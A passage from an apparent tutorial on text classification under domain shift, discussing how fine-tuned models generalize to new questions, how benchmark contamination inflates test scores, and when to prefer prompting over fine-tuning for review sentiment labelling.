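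Training a language model on a single classification question can make it worse at answering others. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) trained models to answer classification questions about texts, then gave them new questions. On a related kind of text, a model trained for a neighbouring task gained 75% of the improvement that direct training would have brought. But when the texts resembled the training data, a model sometimes ignored the new question. After training on whether a user was seeking help with something harmful, one model kept answering that question when asked whether the user was French, though it had answered correctly before the training.

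When a model fine-tuned on one question is asked another about the same kind of text, this is concept shift if X is the text alone, because the same text now has a different correct label. If X includes the prompt, it is covariate shift without overlap, because no training example paired that kind of text with another question. "Answer the question in the prompt" and "answer the usual question" fit all the training labels equally well, so those labels do not favor the first rule. For example, a model fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of phone reviews might still judge sentiment when a shop asks it which reviews mention delivery.

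Martin and Roger largely fixed the problem by training the model on general instructions afterwards, which reduced its performance on the original task only slightly. Mixing the two kinds of data, rather than training on them in sequence, diluted the benefit of the classification examples, because each contributes a single word of output, compared with thousands for an instruction.

The classification training itself didn't measurably reduce scores on a standard test of following instructions. *CLSGen* (2026) reports much greater damage from training only on classification. From the start of training, the model's written answers matched its classifications less and less, and after the 11th pass through the data it had almost lost the ability to generate text. A developer who plans to change the question later should therefore test a fine-tuned model with new questions about familiar reviews.

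### Test reviews that the model has already seen

Public test sets can end up in the text used for pretraining. If a model has memorized the correct labels, its test score overstates its accuracy on new reviews. This contamination can also hide the drop in accuracy caused by a shift. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on source reviews and 78% accurate on new target reviews. If it has memorized the labels of half the target test set, its measured accuracy there is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 78% = 89%, so the measured drop is 1 point instead of 12.

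Information about a dataset can bias a model that hasn't seen the dataset's texts. *DCR* (2025) describes a model trained on text stating that 70% of the examples in a sentiment dataset are neutral. Favouring "neutral" would raise the model's score on that dataset but bias its predictions elsewhere.

The effect of training on test items varies in size. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), adding three copies of six reasoning benchmarks to a model's fine-tuning data raised its average score on them from 42.5% to 53.3%. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted test questions with their answers into pretraining data between 4 and 144 times. The benefit grew with the number of repetitions but could fade as training continued. *IronLLM* (2026) removed test items that overlapped with its training data, and most scores changed by no more than 2.5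 points.

Such a check requires access to the training data, which users of commercial models rarely have. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) adds that people quickly copy new benchmarks to other websites, so even developers who try to exclude them may fail. The Amazon benchmark has been public since 2007. Memorized Amazon reviews are unlikely to explain BERT's results, because it was trained on books and Wikipedia, but we can't assume the same of recent models. Piccolo and colleagues don't know what their zero-shot systems were trained on either.

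The safest test uses reviews written after the model's training data was collected, or reviews that the shop never published. Newer reviews may also discuss new products, so a lower score on them could reflect a real shift rather than contamination. Running an older classifier with known training data on the same reviews helps distinguish the two. If its accuracy holds steady while the newer model's falls, contamination is more likely.

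### Choosing between fine-tuning and prompting

The choice depends mainly on how closely the source's label definition matches the target's. Suppose fine-tuning on labels that follow the target's definition would give an error of 8%, while prompting gives 12%. Now let the source's definition assign the opposite label to a share d of target reviews. If the fine-tuned classifier follows the source's definition equally well on all reviews, its target error is

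0.08 · (1 − d) + 0.92 · d = 0.08 + 0.84d

This exceeds 12% once d, the share of reviews on which the two definitions disagree, is above about 5%, and prompting is then the better choice in this example. The earlier change from a four-star to a three-star cut-off affected 15% of reviews, which would raise the fine-tuned classifier's error to about 21%.

| What the developer has | Reasonable first choice |
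|---|---|
| Thousands of labelled target reviews | Fine-tune on them |
| Source labels under the target's definition, and familiar wording in the target | Fine-tune on the source |
| Source labels under the target's definition, and unusual wording in the target | Continue pretraining on target reviews, then fine-tune on the source |
| Source labels under another definition, or no labels | Prompt with the target's definition |

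A prompt should specify how to label borderline cases, such as a review that praises the product but complains about delivery. A few labelled target examples can convey what the definition leaves out.

A developer can then check the choice on a labelled sample from the target, as with alignment. If a prompted and a fine-tuned model disagree on 15% of reviews, confirming a one-point difference between them would take about 6,000 labels, which the developer could instead use for fine-tuning.
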